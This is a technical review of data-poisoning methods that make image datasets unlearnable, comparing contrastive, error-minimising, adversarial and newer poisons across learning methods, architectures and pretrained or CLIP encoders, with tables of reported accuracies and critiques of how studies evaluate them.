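Contrastive poison made with SimCLR lowers SimCLR's accuracy to 38.7%, but an ordinary supervised network trained on the same images reaches 94.5%, one point below its accuracy when trained on clean data. Supervised training needs only the labels that came with the images, so the poison's worst-case accuracy is 94.5%.

Error-minimising poison has the opposite weakness. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it limited a supervised network to 18.5% accuracy, but all four contrastive methods reached about 89%.

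Average accuracy can be low even when one method learns well from the poisoned data. Contrastive poison made with MoCo has a lower average than transferable unlearnable examples made with SimSiam (60.0% vs. 67.8%), but its worst-case accuracy is ten points higher. The average also depends on how many methods of each kind the researcher includes. Adding four more contrastive methods with similar scores would lower the average for SimCLR-made poison from 62.2% to 58.7%, although the learner could still reach 94.5% accuracy.

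Worst-case accuracy, the maximum across methods, assumes that a learner can recognise which method succeeded. Validation on released images can mislead, as it does for early stopping, so worst-case accuracy is closest to what a learner could get with a small clean test set. Random variation also tends to raise the maximum. For AUE, the worst case of 58.6% is slightly above the highest score in its row, 58.2%. Wang and colleagues, who evaluated their own poisons three times, do not explain the difference, but it could happen if they took the maximum in each run and then averaged the maxima.

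### Transfer between contrastive methods

A poison made with one contrastive method can fail against another. He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with clean probes.

| Poison | Made with | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise | SimCLR | 44.9% | 82.0% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Sample-wise | MoCo | 54.9% | 55.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Sample-wise | BYOL | 65.1% | 64.2% | 59.6% | 65.1% |
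| Class-wise | SimCLR | 68.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| Class-wise | MoCo | 60.9% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| Class-wise | BYOL | 60.7% | 61.8% | 56.9% | 61.8% |

Sample-wise poison made with SimCLR produces the lowest single score in the table, but a learner who switches to BYOL gets 85.4%, the highest.

The slow second encoder in MoCo and BYOL probably explains much of this. In SimCLR, both views of an image pass through the same encoder, so the perturbation only has to make that encoder's two outputs match. In MoCo and BYOL, one view passes through a copy with different weights, so the perturbation has to work across two encoders. A perturbation that does so will often work with one encoder too, but a perturbation made for one is less likely to work across two. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that poison made with SimCLR is even more effective against SimSiam, which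 has no slow encoder, than against SimCLR itself.

He and colleagues tested the role of the second encoder more directly by changing how they crafted the poison. Ordinary MoCo training sends no gradient through the slow encoder. When they crafted sample-wise MoCo poison without this gradient, accuracy was 74.8% with MoCo and 87.2% with BYOL. Sending gradients through both encoders lowered these scores to 55.1% and 71.1%.

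Class-wise poison transfers more evenly, with scores that differ by at most five points between the three methods. He and colleagues suggest that sample-wise poison has more capacity and can become too specialised to one method. The three methods also produce class-wise patterns that look similar, with a chessboard-like texture. But class-wise poison has a weaker effect on SimCLR.

### Contrastive poison and supervised learners

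The 94.5% supervised accuracy for contrastive poison is compatible with the 10.0% to 10.2% that He and colleagues found with all three of their methods for making it. Their result is for class-wise poison, whereas Wang and colleagues state that they focus on sample-wise poisons. Even random class-wise noise brings a supervised network close to chance, so the 10% probably comes from the pattern shared within each class and not from the contrastive optimisation.

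The disagreement over whether contrastive poison harms supervised learners is therefore mostly about which version people mean.

The row for poison made with BYOL is harder to explain. Its supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 11.0%, compared with 94.5% for poisons made with SimCLR and MoCo. On CIFAR-100, accuracy for all three is between 74.4% and 74.7%, close to the 77.4% for clean data. Liu and colleagues, who also focus on sample-wise poisons, got 93.7% for BYOL-made poison on CIFAR-10.

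The 11.0% is close to He and colleagues' 10.1% for class-wise BYOL poison, so Wang and colleagues may have used a class-wise poison in that row. They do not say which version they used, and an error in the table could also explain the number. If the supervised score were near 94%, the poison's worst-case accuracy would rise from 41.8%, the second-best result in the table, to about 94%. The 41.8% is therefore not a reliable result for sample-wise contrastive poison.

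### Combining supervised and contrastive poison

The class-grouping term in *transferable unlearnable examples* gives supervised networks a shortcut and holds them to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it does not make the poison transfer reliably between contrastive methods. BYOL still reaches 79.5% on the version made with SimCLR, and the version made with SimSiam hardly works against any contrastive method on CIFAR-10, including SimSiam.

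Adding a supervised poison to a contrastive one does not work well either. Liu and colleagues made error-minimising and contrastive perturbations separately, each with half of the 8/255 limit, and added them together. Supervised accuracy was 16.0%, but BYOL reached 91.7%. They suggest that a perturbation made for one kind of learner acts like random noise on the other.

Their own method, *transferable poisoning*, trains one shared encoder with two heads. It alternates between the supervised loss and a contrastive loss built from alignment and uniformity, and updates the perturbations after each. Its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 41.7%. Replacing the shared encoder with two separate networks raises this to 84.1%.

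### How AUE and AAP work

Wang and colleagues avoid the contrastive loss altogether. For AUE, short for augmented unlearnable examples, they put a random augmentation $\pi$ inside the error-minimising objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(\pi(x_i+\delta_i);\theta),y_i)\big]$$

The procedure uses the strong augmentations common in contrastive learning: cropping and resizing, colour changes, flips and conversion to grey. On CIFAR-10, it runs for 60 epochs. In each epoch it updates the network on 391 batches and the perturbations on another 391, with five small steps per perturbation update. Gradients pass through the augmentations, so the procedure optimises the perturbations to remain effective after augmentation.

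Augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) adds the same strong augmentations to both stages of adversarial poisoning: training the source network on clean images and crafting the perturbations in 250 steps. The targeted version uses the next class in the list as the target.

Supervised training can imitate contrastive training because it rewards a network for giving every view of an image the same label. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. Suppose the encoder $g$ scales its features to length 1, the head is an invertible linear map from $n$ features to $n$ class scores, and the average squared error per score is at most $\varepsilon$. By Markov's inequality, a random view has an error of at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with probability at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. So with probability at least $1-2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the scores for two views $\pi(x)$ and $\tau(x)$ both lie within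 $\sqrt{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ of the correct answer, and within twice that distance of each other. If $\sigma_n$ is the smallest factor by which the head can scale a distance, then

$$\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\|<\frac{2\sqrt{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}}{\sigma_n}$$

A low supervised loss therefore forces the two views' features together, as a contrastive loss does. A contrastive loss also pushes different images apart, which supervised training does less to encourage. The proof does not cover the networks in the experiments either. A ResNet-18 maps 512 features to ten scores on CIFAR-10, so two views can have different features and still get identical scores.

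The experiments are better evidence that the augmentations matter. The table shows SimCLR accuracy on CIFAR-10 for poisons that Wang and colleagues crafted with only some of the strong augmentations.

| Strong augmentations used | AUE | AAP, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 52.3% |
| Colour changes only | 79.4% | 52.9% |
| Conversion to grey only | 58.7% | 52.0% |
| Cropping only | 88.7% | 44.9% |
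| All three | 52.4% | 39.1% |

Converting images to grey accounts for most of the improvement in AUE, while cropping matters more for AAP. SimCLR turns some views grey, which weakens perturbations made mainly of colour differences, so an error-minimising poison must contain patterns that remain visible in grey.

AUE and AAP are also faster. On one graphics card, AUE takes 2.7 hours for a CIFAR dataset and AAP takes 2.2, compared with 8.5 hours for transferable unlearnable examples made with MoCo and 48 for contrastive poison made with SimCLR.

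### Repeated tests by another group

Liu and colleagues tested many of the same poisons with the same five methods, which allows a direct comparison of worst-case accuracy.

| Poison | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, SimCLR | 94.5% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 73.2% |
| Adversarial, targeted | 53.8% | 76.7% | 28.8% | 29.0% |
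| Transferable unlearnable examples, SimCLR | 79.5% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 55.4% |
| AUE | 58.6% | 64.8% | 19.2% | 63.2% |
| AAP, targeted | 43.3% | 48.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| Transferable poisoning | 61.8% | 38.6% | 27.0% | 16.5% |

The two papers' results for targeted AAP agree fairly well, but their results for AUE on CIFAR-100 differ by 44 points. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the four contrastive methods score between 60.8% and 63.2% on AUE data, almost as high as on clean data. Ordinary error-minimising poison gives similar scores, so their copy of AUE may have used augmentations that were too weak. Neither paper establishes this.

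The results for transferable poisoning differ at least partly because the method changed. Wang and colleagues describe a version that combines contrastive and adversarial poison, whereas the June 2024 version uses error-minimising poison for the supervised part. When Liu and colleagues put adversarial poison back in, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 56.5%, much closer to Wang and colleagues' figure.

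Each group found that its own poison worked best on CIFAR-10. Independent tests on the same poisoned images would be more convincing than either ranking.

### More classes and larger images

The next table gives worst-case accuracy for AUE and targeted AAP on all five of Wang and colleagues' datasets. The last two columns show how much of the normal gain over chance remains with the most successful learning method.

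| Dataset | Clean | AUE | AAP | Gain kept, AUE | Gain kept, AAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 58.6% | 43.3% | 57% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 19.2% | 21.3% | 24% | 27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 53.5% | 11.7% | 28.4% | 21% | 53% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 66.2% | 20.4% | 43.8% | 30% | 66% |
| ImageNet-100 | 77.8% | 7.5% | 24.8% | 8% | 31% |

AUE is the weaker of the two on CIFAR-10 but much stronger on the three ImageNet datasets. Its 7.5% on ImageNet-100 is the strongest result in the paper, but Wang and colleagues did not test any earlier poison on that dataset. Liu and colleagues got much higher accuracies for AUE on Tiny-ImageNet and Mini-ImageNet and did not repeat the ImageNet-100 test.

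The CIFAR-100 results also show that supervised learning can be more accurate than contrastive learning on poisoned data. With untargeted adversarial poison, a supervised network reaches 42.7% accuracy, while all four contrastive methods reach 14.0% or less.

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues tested seven poisons on ImageNet-100 with supervised learning and SimCLR in *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (2024). SimCLR was more accurate than supervised learning on six of them, scoring from 26.1% to 65.3%. On the seventh, contrastive poison, SimCLR reached only 14.8%, while a supervised network reached 57.5%. A supervised network trained on clean data reached 77.7%, but it had 130,000 images and the poisoned network had only 26,000, so the smaller training set could explain the whole drop. On CIFAR-10, with all 50,000 images, the same kind of poison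 lowered supervised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

A poison that filters the images of each class with a different random convolution had the lowest worst-case accuracy of the seven, 26.1%. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2024) also found this poison the most robust earlier method across supervised and self-supervised learning, though still inadequate against self-supervised learning. In Styborski and colleagues' test, SimCLR reached 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 poisoned this way.

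### Supervised contrastive learning and FixMatch

Some methods lie between supervised and contrastive learning. *Supervised contrastive learning* uses labels to pull together the features of all images in a class, not only views of the same image. *FixMatch* trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. When the network confidently predicts a label for a mildly altered version of an unlabelled image, FixMatch trains it to give a strongly altered version the same label.

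Wang and colleagues tested both methods on their own poisons. FixMatch had 4,000 labelled images on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100.

| Learning method | Dataset | No poison | AUE | AAP, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | CIFAR-100 | 72.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 30.0% | 18.7% |
| FixMatch | CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 12.0% | 25.5% |

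Seven of the eight scores on poisoned data are below the worst-case accuracy found with the original five methods. The exception is FixMatch on CIFAR-100, which raises the worst-case accuracy of targeted AAP from 21.3% to 25.5%.

Adding supervised contrastive learning matters more in Liu and colleagues' results. With the original five methods, untargeted AAP has a lower worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 than targeted AAP (41.6% vs. 48.6%). Supervised contrastive learning reaches 54.5% on the untargeted version but only 25.2% on the targeted one, so including it reverses the ranking. It also reaches 84.2% on transferable unlearnable examples, where ordinary supervised learning gets 29.4%. A poison that blocks one way of learning from labels can therefore fail against another.

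### Other architectures

A learner can also use a different network. Wang and colleagues made their poisons with ResNet-18 and tested them on four other convolutional networks, using supervised learning and SimCLR. Most accuracies were close to those for ResNet-18, but a supervised VGG-19 reached 43.5% on untargeted AAP, above that poison's worst case of 35.5%.

More recent tests include networks with very different designs. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) made poisons with ResNet-18 and trained other supervised networks on them from scratch. These included Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in small windows, and MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches using only fully connected layers.

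| Poison | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | MLP-Mixer | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 17.9% | 24.4% | 15.4% | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 13.4% | 26.3% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 49.8% |
| Provably unlearnable examples | 12.6% | 20.1% | 13.1% | 12.5% | 34.2% |
| FUSE | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.5% |

Swin-T reaches 49.8% accuracy on transferable unlearnable examples, a result that a test on convolutional networks alone would have missed. The vision transformer learns poorly from small images and reaches only 72.3% on clean CIFAR-10, which partly explains its low scores on poisoned data. Under error-minimising poison, it keeps about 23% of the above-chance accuracy it gains from clean data, compared with 9% for ResNet-50.

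*DiffUE* (2026) likewise reports that poisons made with ResNet-18 transfer better to similar architectures. It also maps the image regions that influence each network. These maps show that some networks trained on an earlier poison still rely on a dog's face to recognise a dog, while networks trained on the new poison rely on other regions.

These newer tests cover a wide range of networks but mostly one learning method. A poison that prevents a Swin-T from learning under supervised training might still fail under contrastive training, so testing architectures and learning methods separately can miss the combination that reaches the highest accuracy.

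### Untested learning methods

Worst-case accuracy is the highest accuracy that any tested method reaches, so testing another method can raise it but cannot lower it. Apart from random variation, a published figure is therefore a lower bound on what learners could achieve. Clean probes and pretrained starting points could raise that figure.

Masked autoencoders have rarely been tested on poisoned photographs, which is an important gap. They hide much of an image and train a network to reconstruct the missing parts, without labels or pairs of views. A perturbation of at most 8/255 contributes little to the reconstruction error, so this training may do little to make a network rely on the poison, though that is only a conjecture.

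The closest recent evidence concerns graphs, data made of nodes and links. *MUGEN* (2026) tested whether perturbations made with supervised models also work against GraphMAE, which reconstructs hidden node features, and GRACE, a contrastive method. The perturbations lowered the performance of both. This result may not extend to images, because many supervised poisons for photographs fail against contrastive learning.

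The common tests of image poisons also leave out training from scratch on images and captions. The bibliography of *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025) includes a 2024 poison designed for contrastive learning on image-text pairs, so researchers have begun to target this kind of training. But in their own image-text experiment, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned part of a pretrained model. A model trained on captions may also not need the class labels that many poisons base their shortcuts on.

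## Tests that start from a pretrained encoder

Many learners download a pretrained encoder and adapt it to their own images, which takes fewer labels and less computing than training one from scratch. The poisoned images then affect only the last stage of training.

### Two experiments with a frozen encoder

In the probe tests described so far, the encoder trains on poisoned images, and the researcher then freezes it to measure what it learned. In a pretrained test, the encoder $g_0$ trains elsewhere on clean images, and only the head $h$ trains on the poisoned ones:

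$$h\in\arg\min_h\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(h(g_0(x_i+\delta_i)),y_i\big)$$

Some versions also fine-tune part or all of the encoder. High accuracy after training an encoder on poisoned data means the encoder learned useful features despite the poison, whereas high accuracy in a pretrained test means only that the poison did not stop the learner from using features the encoder already had.

The two experiments can give opposite results for the same type of poison, because sample-wise error-minimising poison can ruin an encoder during training but does little to a head fitted on a good encoder. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained an encoder on this poison and fitted a new head to clean images, accuracy was 39.56%, barely above that of an untrained encoder. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a head fitted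 to images with this poison, on top of an encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, reached 82.16%.

### Why existing features weaken a poison

A network trained from scratch starts with random filters, so it learns the poison's shortcut first, and its loss falls close to zero before it learns to recognise the objects.

A pretrained network already has filters for edges, textures and parts of objects. The head can link these features to the labels within a few updates, which lowers the loss and leaves little training pressure to learn a detector for the poison. If the early layers are frozen, the network can't learn new low-level filters, and the later layers receive only the part of the perturbation that the existing filters pass on.

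The head therefore trains on features that are close to the clean ones. Suppose a pretrained encoder gives clean cats the features (1, 0) and clean dogs (−1, 0), and the poison moves them only to (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). A head trained on the poisoned features by gradient descent from zero weights gives the first feature ten times the weight of the second and classifies every clean image correctly. The poisoned head on the "shifted" encoder scored only 50% because the poison erased the first feature.

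Two studies from 2026 support this account. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* compared the features of clean and poisoned images at each depth of a ResNet. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.98 through the first two blocks of a pretrained network with frozen early layers, but fell steadily with depth in a network trained from scratch. The paper attributes this to frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in broad, smooth structures, which pretrained early filters mainly respond to, while the poisons have relatively more in fine detail. *When Priors Backfire* replaced the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time, and found that accuracy after training on poisoned data fell steadily as more layers were replaced.

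But pretrained encoders can't filter out every small perturbation. Adversarial poison is designed to mislead a frozen network trained on clean data, so it should work better than error-minimising poison against a fixed encoder, at least if the data owner made it using a similar encoder. None of the 2026 comparisons of pretrained networks described here includes the standard adversarial poison, which is a significant gap.

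### Loading weights and freezing them

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of starting from pretrained weights separately from the effect of freezing them. They used a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on clean CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 trained with a version of MoCo on ImageNet. The downstream task was always CIFAR-10, with error-minimising poison on every training image. The last column shows how much of the normal gain over chance remains.

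| Starting weights | Trained on the poison | Clean data | Poisoned data | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ResNet-18 | Whole network | 94.77% | 19.93% | 12% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | Whole network | 95.22% | 68.79% | 69% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | Head only | 89.71% | 82.16% | 91% |
| Random, ResNet-50 | Whole network | 94.42% | 18.89% | 11% |
| MoCo on ImageNet | Whole network | 95.09% | 66.05% | 66% |
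| MoCo on ImageNet | Head only | 93.03% | 85.15% | 91% |

Most of the recovery comes from good starting weights. Freezing them lowers accuracy by a few points on clean data but raises it by 13 to 19 points on poisoned data. For the head-only rows, Lu and colleagues crafted the poison against the same fixed encoder the learner used, so a mismatch between the owner's network and the learner's can't explain why the poison failed.

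The two random-start rows are Huang and colleagues' published figures, not new runs. The SimCLR rows describe an unlikely situation, because anyone who trained an encoder on the clean CIFAR-10 images would already have the unpoisoned originals. The ImageNet rows don't have this problem, and their results are nearly the same.

### Injecting images and perturbing the whole set

Most of Lu and colleagues' paper concerns a different threat, in which an attacker adds harmful images to a clean training set. They measure the attack by the *poisoning fraction*, the number of added images divided by the number of clean ones. At 3%, the learner trains on 50,000 clean images and 1,500 poisoned ones. At 100%, half of the combined set is clean. When a data owner perturbs the whole set, no clean images remain, so they write the fraction as infinite.

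A 3% attack is not simply a weaker form of unlearnable data, because the limits on each image also differ. An owner usually keeps changes within 8/255, whereas an attacker may change an injected image much more unless the learner screens for unusual images.

Their main injection method, gradient cancelling, first chooses head weights $\hat\omega$ that give poor test accuracy. It then searches for a set of poisoned images $\nu$ whose gradient offsets that of the clean images $\mu$:

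$$\nabla_\omega\mathcal{L}(g_0(\mu);\hat\omega)+\nabla_\omega\mathcal{L}(g_0(\nu);\hat\omega)=0$$

When this holds, nothing in training pushes the model away from the bad weights. With the ImageNet encoder, 1,500 unconstrained images lowered accuracy from 93.03% to 53.68%, but their values were about 290 times larger than normal and they no longer looked like photographs. When the images were constrained to resemble real ones, accuracy fell only to 88.63%.

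A second method, feature matching, first finds harmful feature vectors and then looks for images that produce them. It lowered accuracy to 71.50% with 1,500 images. Removing the 181 images with abnormally large values brought accuracy back to 85.82%, about the same as when error-minimising poison covers all 50,000 images (85.15%). When Lu and colleagues inserted harmful features directly, without finding matching images, accuracy fell to 50.01%. Harmful features therefore easily degrade the head, but normal-looking images that produce them are hard to find.

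In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove for idealised data that a linear classifier can resist even the best possible injection attack if the two classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can choose poisoned points only from a small set. In their experiments, injecting 3% poisoned data raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits but by more than 30 on a spam email dataset.

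A good encoder separates classes well, so the theory may help to explain why a head on one resists injection. Separation doesn't fully explain this resistance, though, because Lu and colleagues' ImageNet encoder gave higher clean accuracy than their CIFAR-10 encoder but was easier to attack. The theory also assumes that the clean images remain in the training set, where they help the head learn the right classes. When the whole set is perturbed, the head's accuracy depends on how far the perturbations move the features.

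### Fine-tuning the whole network

*When Priors Backfire*, published in March 2026, covers more poisons. It starts from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tunes every layer on poisoned CIFAR-10. The table compares this with training from random weights.

| Poison | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain kept, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tabulated | 84.10% | 100% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% | 70% |
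| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% | 98% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% | 87% |
| Hand-designed separable patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% | 60% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 23.17% | 18% |
| 14A | 41.34% | 65.70% | 75% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 6% |

(Game unlearnable examples come from a generator network trained on a game between owner and learner, and 14A is a generator that uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. BAIT is the paper's own method.)

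Transferable unlearnable examples keep a network trained from scratch near chance accuracy but have almost no effect on the pretrained network. Game unlearnable examples still seem to work on the pretrained network, but they don't work on other pretrained networks. After training on them, a pretrained ResNet-50 reaches 71.42% accuracy and a pretrained DenseNet-121 reaches 72.31%.

Pretraining helps more when it is more relevant to the task. With error-minimising poison on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet, 48.58% after CIFAR-100 and 28.33% after SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. This fits the idea that the network falls back on features it already has, since features for digits help little in telling cats from trucks.

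The learning rate could explain part of the difference from training from scratch. *When Priors Backfire* fine-tunes at a rate of 0.001, well below the usual 0.1 for new networks. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* found that low rates and early stopping could bring randomly initialised networks above 60% accuracy on some poisons, including the autoregressive one. The layer-replacement experiment suggests that the pretrained features matter too, but the cleanest control would be to train a randomly initialised network at the same low rate.

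The clean score of 84.10% is also about ten points below what a ResNet-18 reaches when trained from scratch, possibly because the first layers of an ImageNet network suit much larger photographs. A learner who adapted the network better might also score higher on the poisoned data.

### How BAIT uses wrong labels

Error-minimising poison rewards a perturbation when the network gives the right label to a poisoned image. A pretrained network can give that label by recognising the object, so the perturbation doesn't have to contribute much. BAIT, short for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets", removes this way out. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a wrong class $j$, it solves

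$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta_j;\theta),j)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta_y;\theta),y)\big]$$

Each class has one perturbation pattern. In the inner problem, a pretrained network trains on cat pictures with the cat pattern and the label "cat", just as a learner would. In the outer problem, the owner puts the dog pattern on a cat picture and adjusts the pattern until the network classifies the picture as "dog". The pattern therefore has to be strong enough to override the cat features in the picture. The owner uses the wrong labels only to craft the patterns, and releases cat pictures with the cat pattern and the correct label.

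The method simulates one training step instead of solving the inner problem fully. It also uses progressively harder wrong classes in three stages, starting with the class the network most easily confuses with the true one, then a random class, and finally the least similar class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with two and 14.40% with all three.

BAIT's wrong-label objective matters more than crafting the poison on a pretrained network. Crafting error-minimising poison on a pretrained network lowers the learner's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.82% to 59.84%. BAIT limits a pretrained learner's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 22.83% when crafted on a randomly initialised network and 20.77% when crafted on a pretrained network.

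That CIFAR-100 result is weaker than the CIFAR-10 result. Clean fine-tuning reaches 55.73%, and fine-tuning on the poisoned data still achieves about 36% of the clean gain over chance. BAIT is also a class-wise poison, and even random class-wise noise is very effective against networks trained from scratch. Testing random class-wise noise on the pretrained network would show how much BAIT's optimisation adds, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

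### Freezing the early layers

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, from May 2026, compares three training procedures, which it calls paradigms:

- **Full training** starts from random weights and freezes nothing.
- **Standard pretraining and fine-tuning** loads a network trained on another dataset, freezes its first convolutional layer and first block, and trains the rest on the poisoned images.
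- **Semantic-focused pretraining and fine-tuning** freezes the same layers, but during pretraining it attaches small classifiers to the early layers, so that their features already help to predict the class.

The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10. The three middle columns are for standard pretraining on different datasets. The semantic-focused network was pretrained on CIFAR-100.

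| Poison | Full training | ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Semantic-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 65.19% | 53.63% | 57.71% | 72.04% |
| Neural tangent | 11.83% | 66.77% | 52.14% | 61.33% | 69.66% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25% | 50.42% | 32.75% | 52.48% | 56.23% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 64.05% | 62.38% | 53.65% | 66.91% |
| SHR | 12.06% | 46.88% | 33.57% | 49.82% | 60.55% |
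| VTG | 16.58% | 63.51% | 54.92% | 55.15% | 70.78% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.62% | 55.29% | 54.11% | 59.59% | 67.40% |
| SSC | 12.34% | 32.96% | 22.68% | 38.27% | 47.17% |

(SHR aims for robustness to countermeasures, and VTG is a generator designed to transfer between networks and datasets.)

Shallow semantic camouflage (SSC) is the paper's own poison. While crafting it, the owner penalises differences between the early-layer features of the poisoned images and those a pretrained reference network gives the clean images, so that the perturbation would pass through the early layers like ordinary image content and mislead the later ones. Models trained on SSC have the lowest accuracy in every pretrained column, but the poison still loses much of its effect.

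Accuracy depends heavily on which layers the learner freezes. With autoregressive poison, freezing the first two blocks gives 79.27% accuracy, while freezing the last two gives 12.41%. Accuracy in the main comparison is 64.05%, so the paper's standard setting isn't the most favourable one for the learner.

The study doesn't separate the effect of freezing layers from that of loading pretrained weights, however. Its experiment on frozen blocks includes a column with nothing frozen, but all five poison scores in that column equal the scores for training from scratch. *When Priors Backfire* helps fill this gap. Its fully trainable ImageNet-pretrained network reaches only 23.17% accuracy when trained on Game unlearnable examples, compared with 55.29% in the first study with early layers frozen. Freezing the first block in *When Priors Backfire* also made accuracy jump for this poison. The two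 training recipes differ, so freezing may not explain the whole 32-point difference.

The owner can also craft a poison on the exact weights that the learner will load. In the hardest case tested, with the first two blocks frozen, the best such poison limited the learner to 28.19% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 45% or more when the learner loaded different weights. The paper calls matching weights unrealistic. That seems too strong, since many learners download the same few public models, but the owner can't control which one they choose.

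### The learner's accuracy without the released images

Chance is the wrong baseline for a pretrained network, which may classify well before it trains on any of the owner's images. A pretrained test needs two controls. The first trains the same encoder in the same way on clean copies of the released images, giving accuracy $a_{\text{clean}}$. The second gives the same encoder none of the released images, or only the few clean ones that the learner already has, giving $a_{\text{without}}$. The share of the released data's value that survives the poison is then

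$$s=\frac{a_{\text{poisoned}}-a_{\text{without}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{without}}}$$

An $s$ of 1 means the poison had no effect, 0 means the released images were useless to this learner, and a negative value means they made it worse.

The second control is easy with CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with written class names (*zero-shot* classification). In June 2026, Cai and colleagues tested a CLIP model with a large ResNet as its image encoder. They froze the text encoder and all of the image encoder except its last block and the pooling layer after it, then fine-tuned those two parts on poisoned CIFAR-10 with CLIP's usual image-text objective.

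| Training images | Accuracy | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 79.21% | 0% |
| Clean | 90.52% | 100% |
| Error-minimising | 90.19% | 97% |
| Hand-designed separable patterns | 90.44% | 99% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 90.49% | 100% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 89.69% | 93% |
| Provably unlearnable examples | 89.63% | 92% |
| FUSE | 86.24% | 62% |

Cai and colleagues' own poison, FUSE, holds a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 9.41% accuracy, but CLIP still gains 7 points from the FUSE images. They describe the effect on CLIP as a 4.28-point drop from clean training. That comparison makes the effect look smaller than it is, because clean images would have added only 11.31 points. Even so, none of the six poisons made the released images useless.

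An owner of such pictures also can't push a learner's accuracy below the zero-shot score of 79%, because the learner can always skip fine-tuning. This minimum is much lower for classes that the pretrained model doesn't know, such as the faces of private individuals, so CIFAR-10 is a poor stand-in for the data that owners most want to protect.

*When Priors Backfire* includes a version of the second control in which the learner also has some clean images. With 90% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its pretrained ResNet-18 reaches 67.57% accuracy when trained on the clean tenth alone. Adding the poisoned images raises this to 71.88% for BAIT, 77.28% for error-minimising poison and 82.97% for transferable unlearnable examples, so $s$ is 26%, 59% and 93% respectively. For most of the poisons at this ratio, the gains are too large to fit the paper's view that networks learn little from poisoned images.

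*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* gives clean scores for its experiment on frozen blocks but not for its main comparison, and it doesn't test the encoder without the released images. These omissions are a particular problem where it pretrains on ImageNet and then poisons Tiny-ImageNet, whose pictures and classes come from ImageNet, because the network has already learned those classes from clean, labelled photographs. *When Priors Backfire* avoids this overlap in one experiment by pretraining on 100 ImageNet classes and poisoning 100 others. Accuracy in that experiment is 24.22% with BAIT and between 37.72% and 59.44% with the five earlier poisons.

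### Encoders released after the poison

Face recognition researchers met this problem earlier because their systems commonly use a fixed pretrained encoder. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey, two public tools that perturb a user's photos before they are posted. Both tools compute adversarial perturbations against known face encoders and rely on those perturbations transferring to other encoders. In the main tests, the researchers poisoned all the online pictures of one celebrity at a time. The recogniser then gave each clean test photo the name attached to its nearest neighbour in the encoder's feature space.

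Fawkes and LowKey failed against newer encoders. Fawkes, released in July 2020, didn't work against MagFace, a face encoder released in March 2021. LowKey didn't work against a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. The learner in these tests did nothing to counter the poison and didn't need to know about it.

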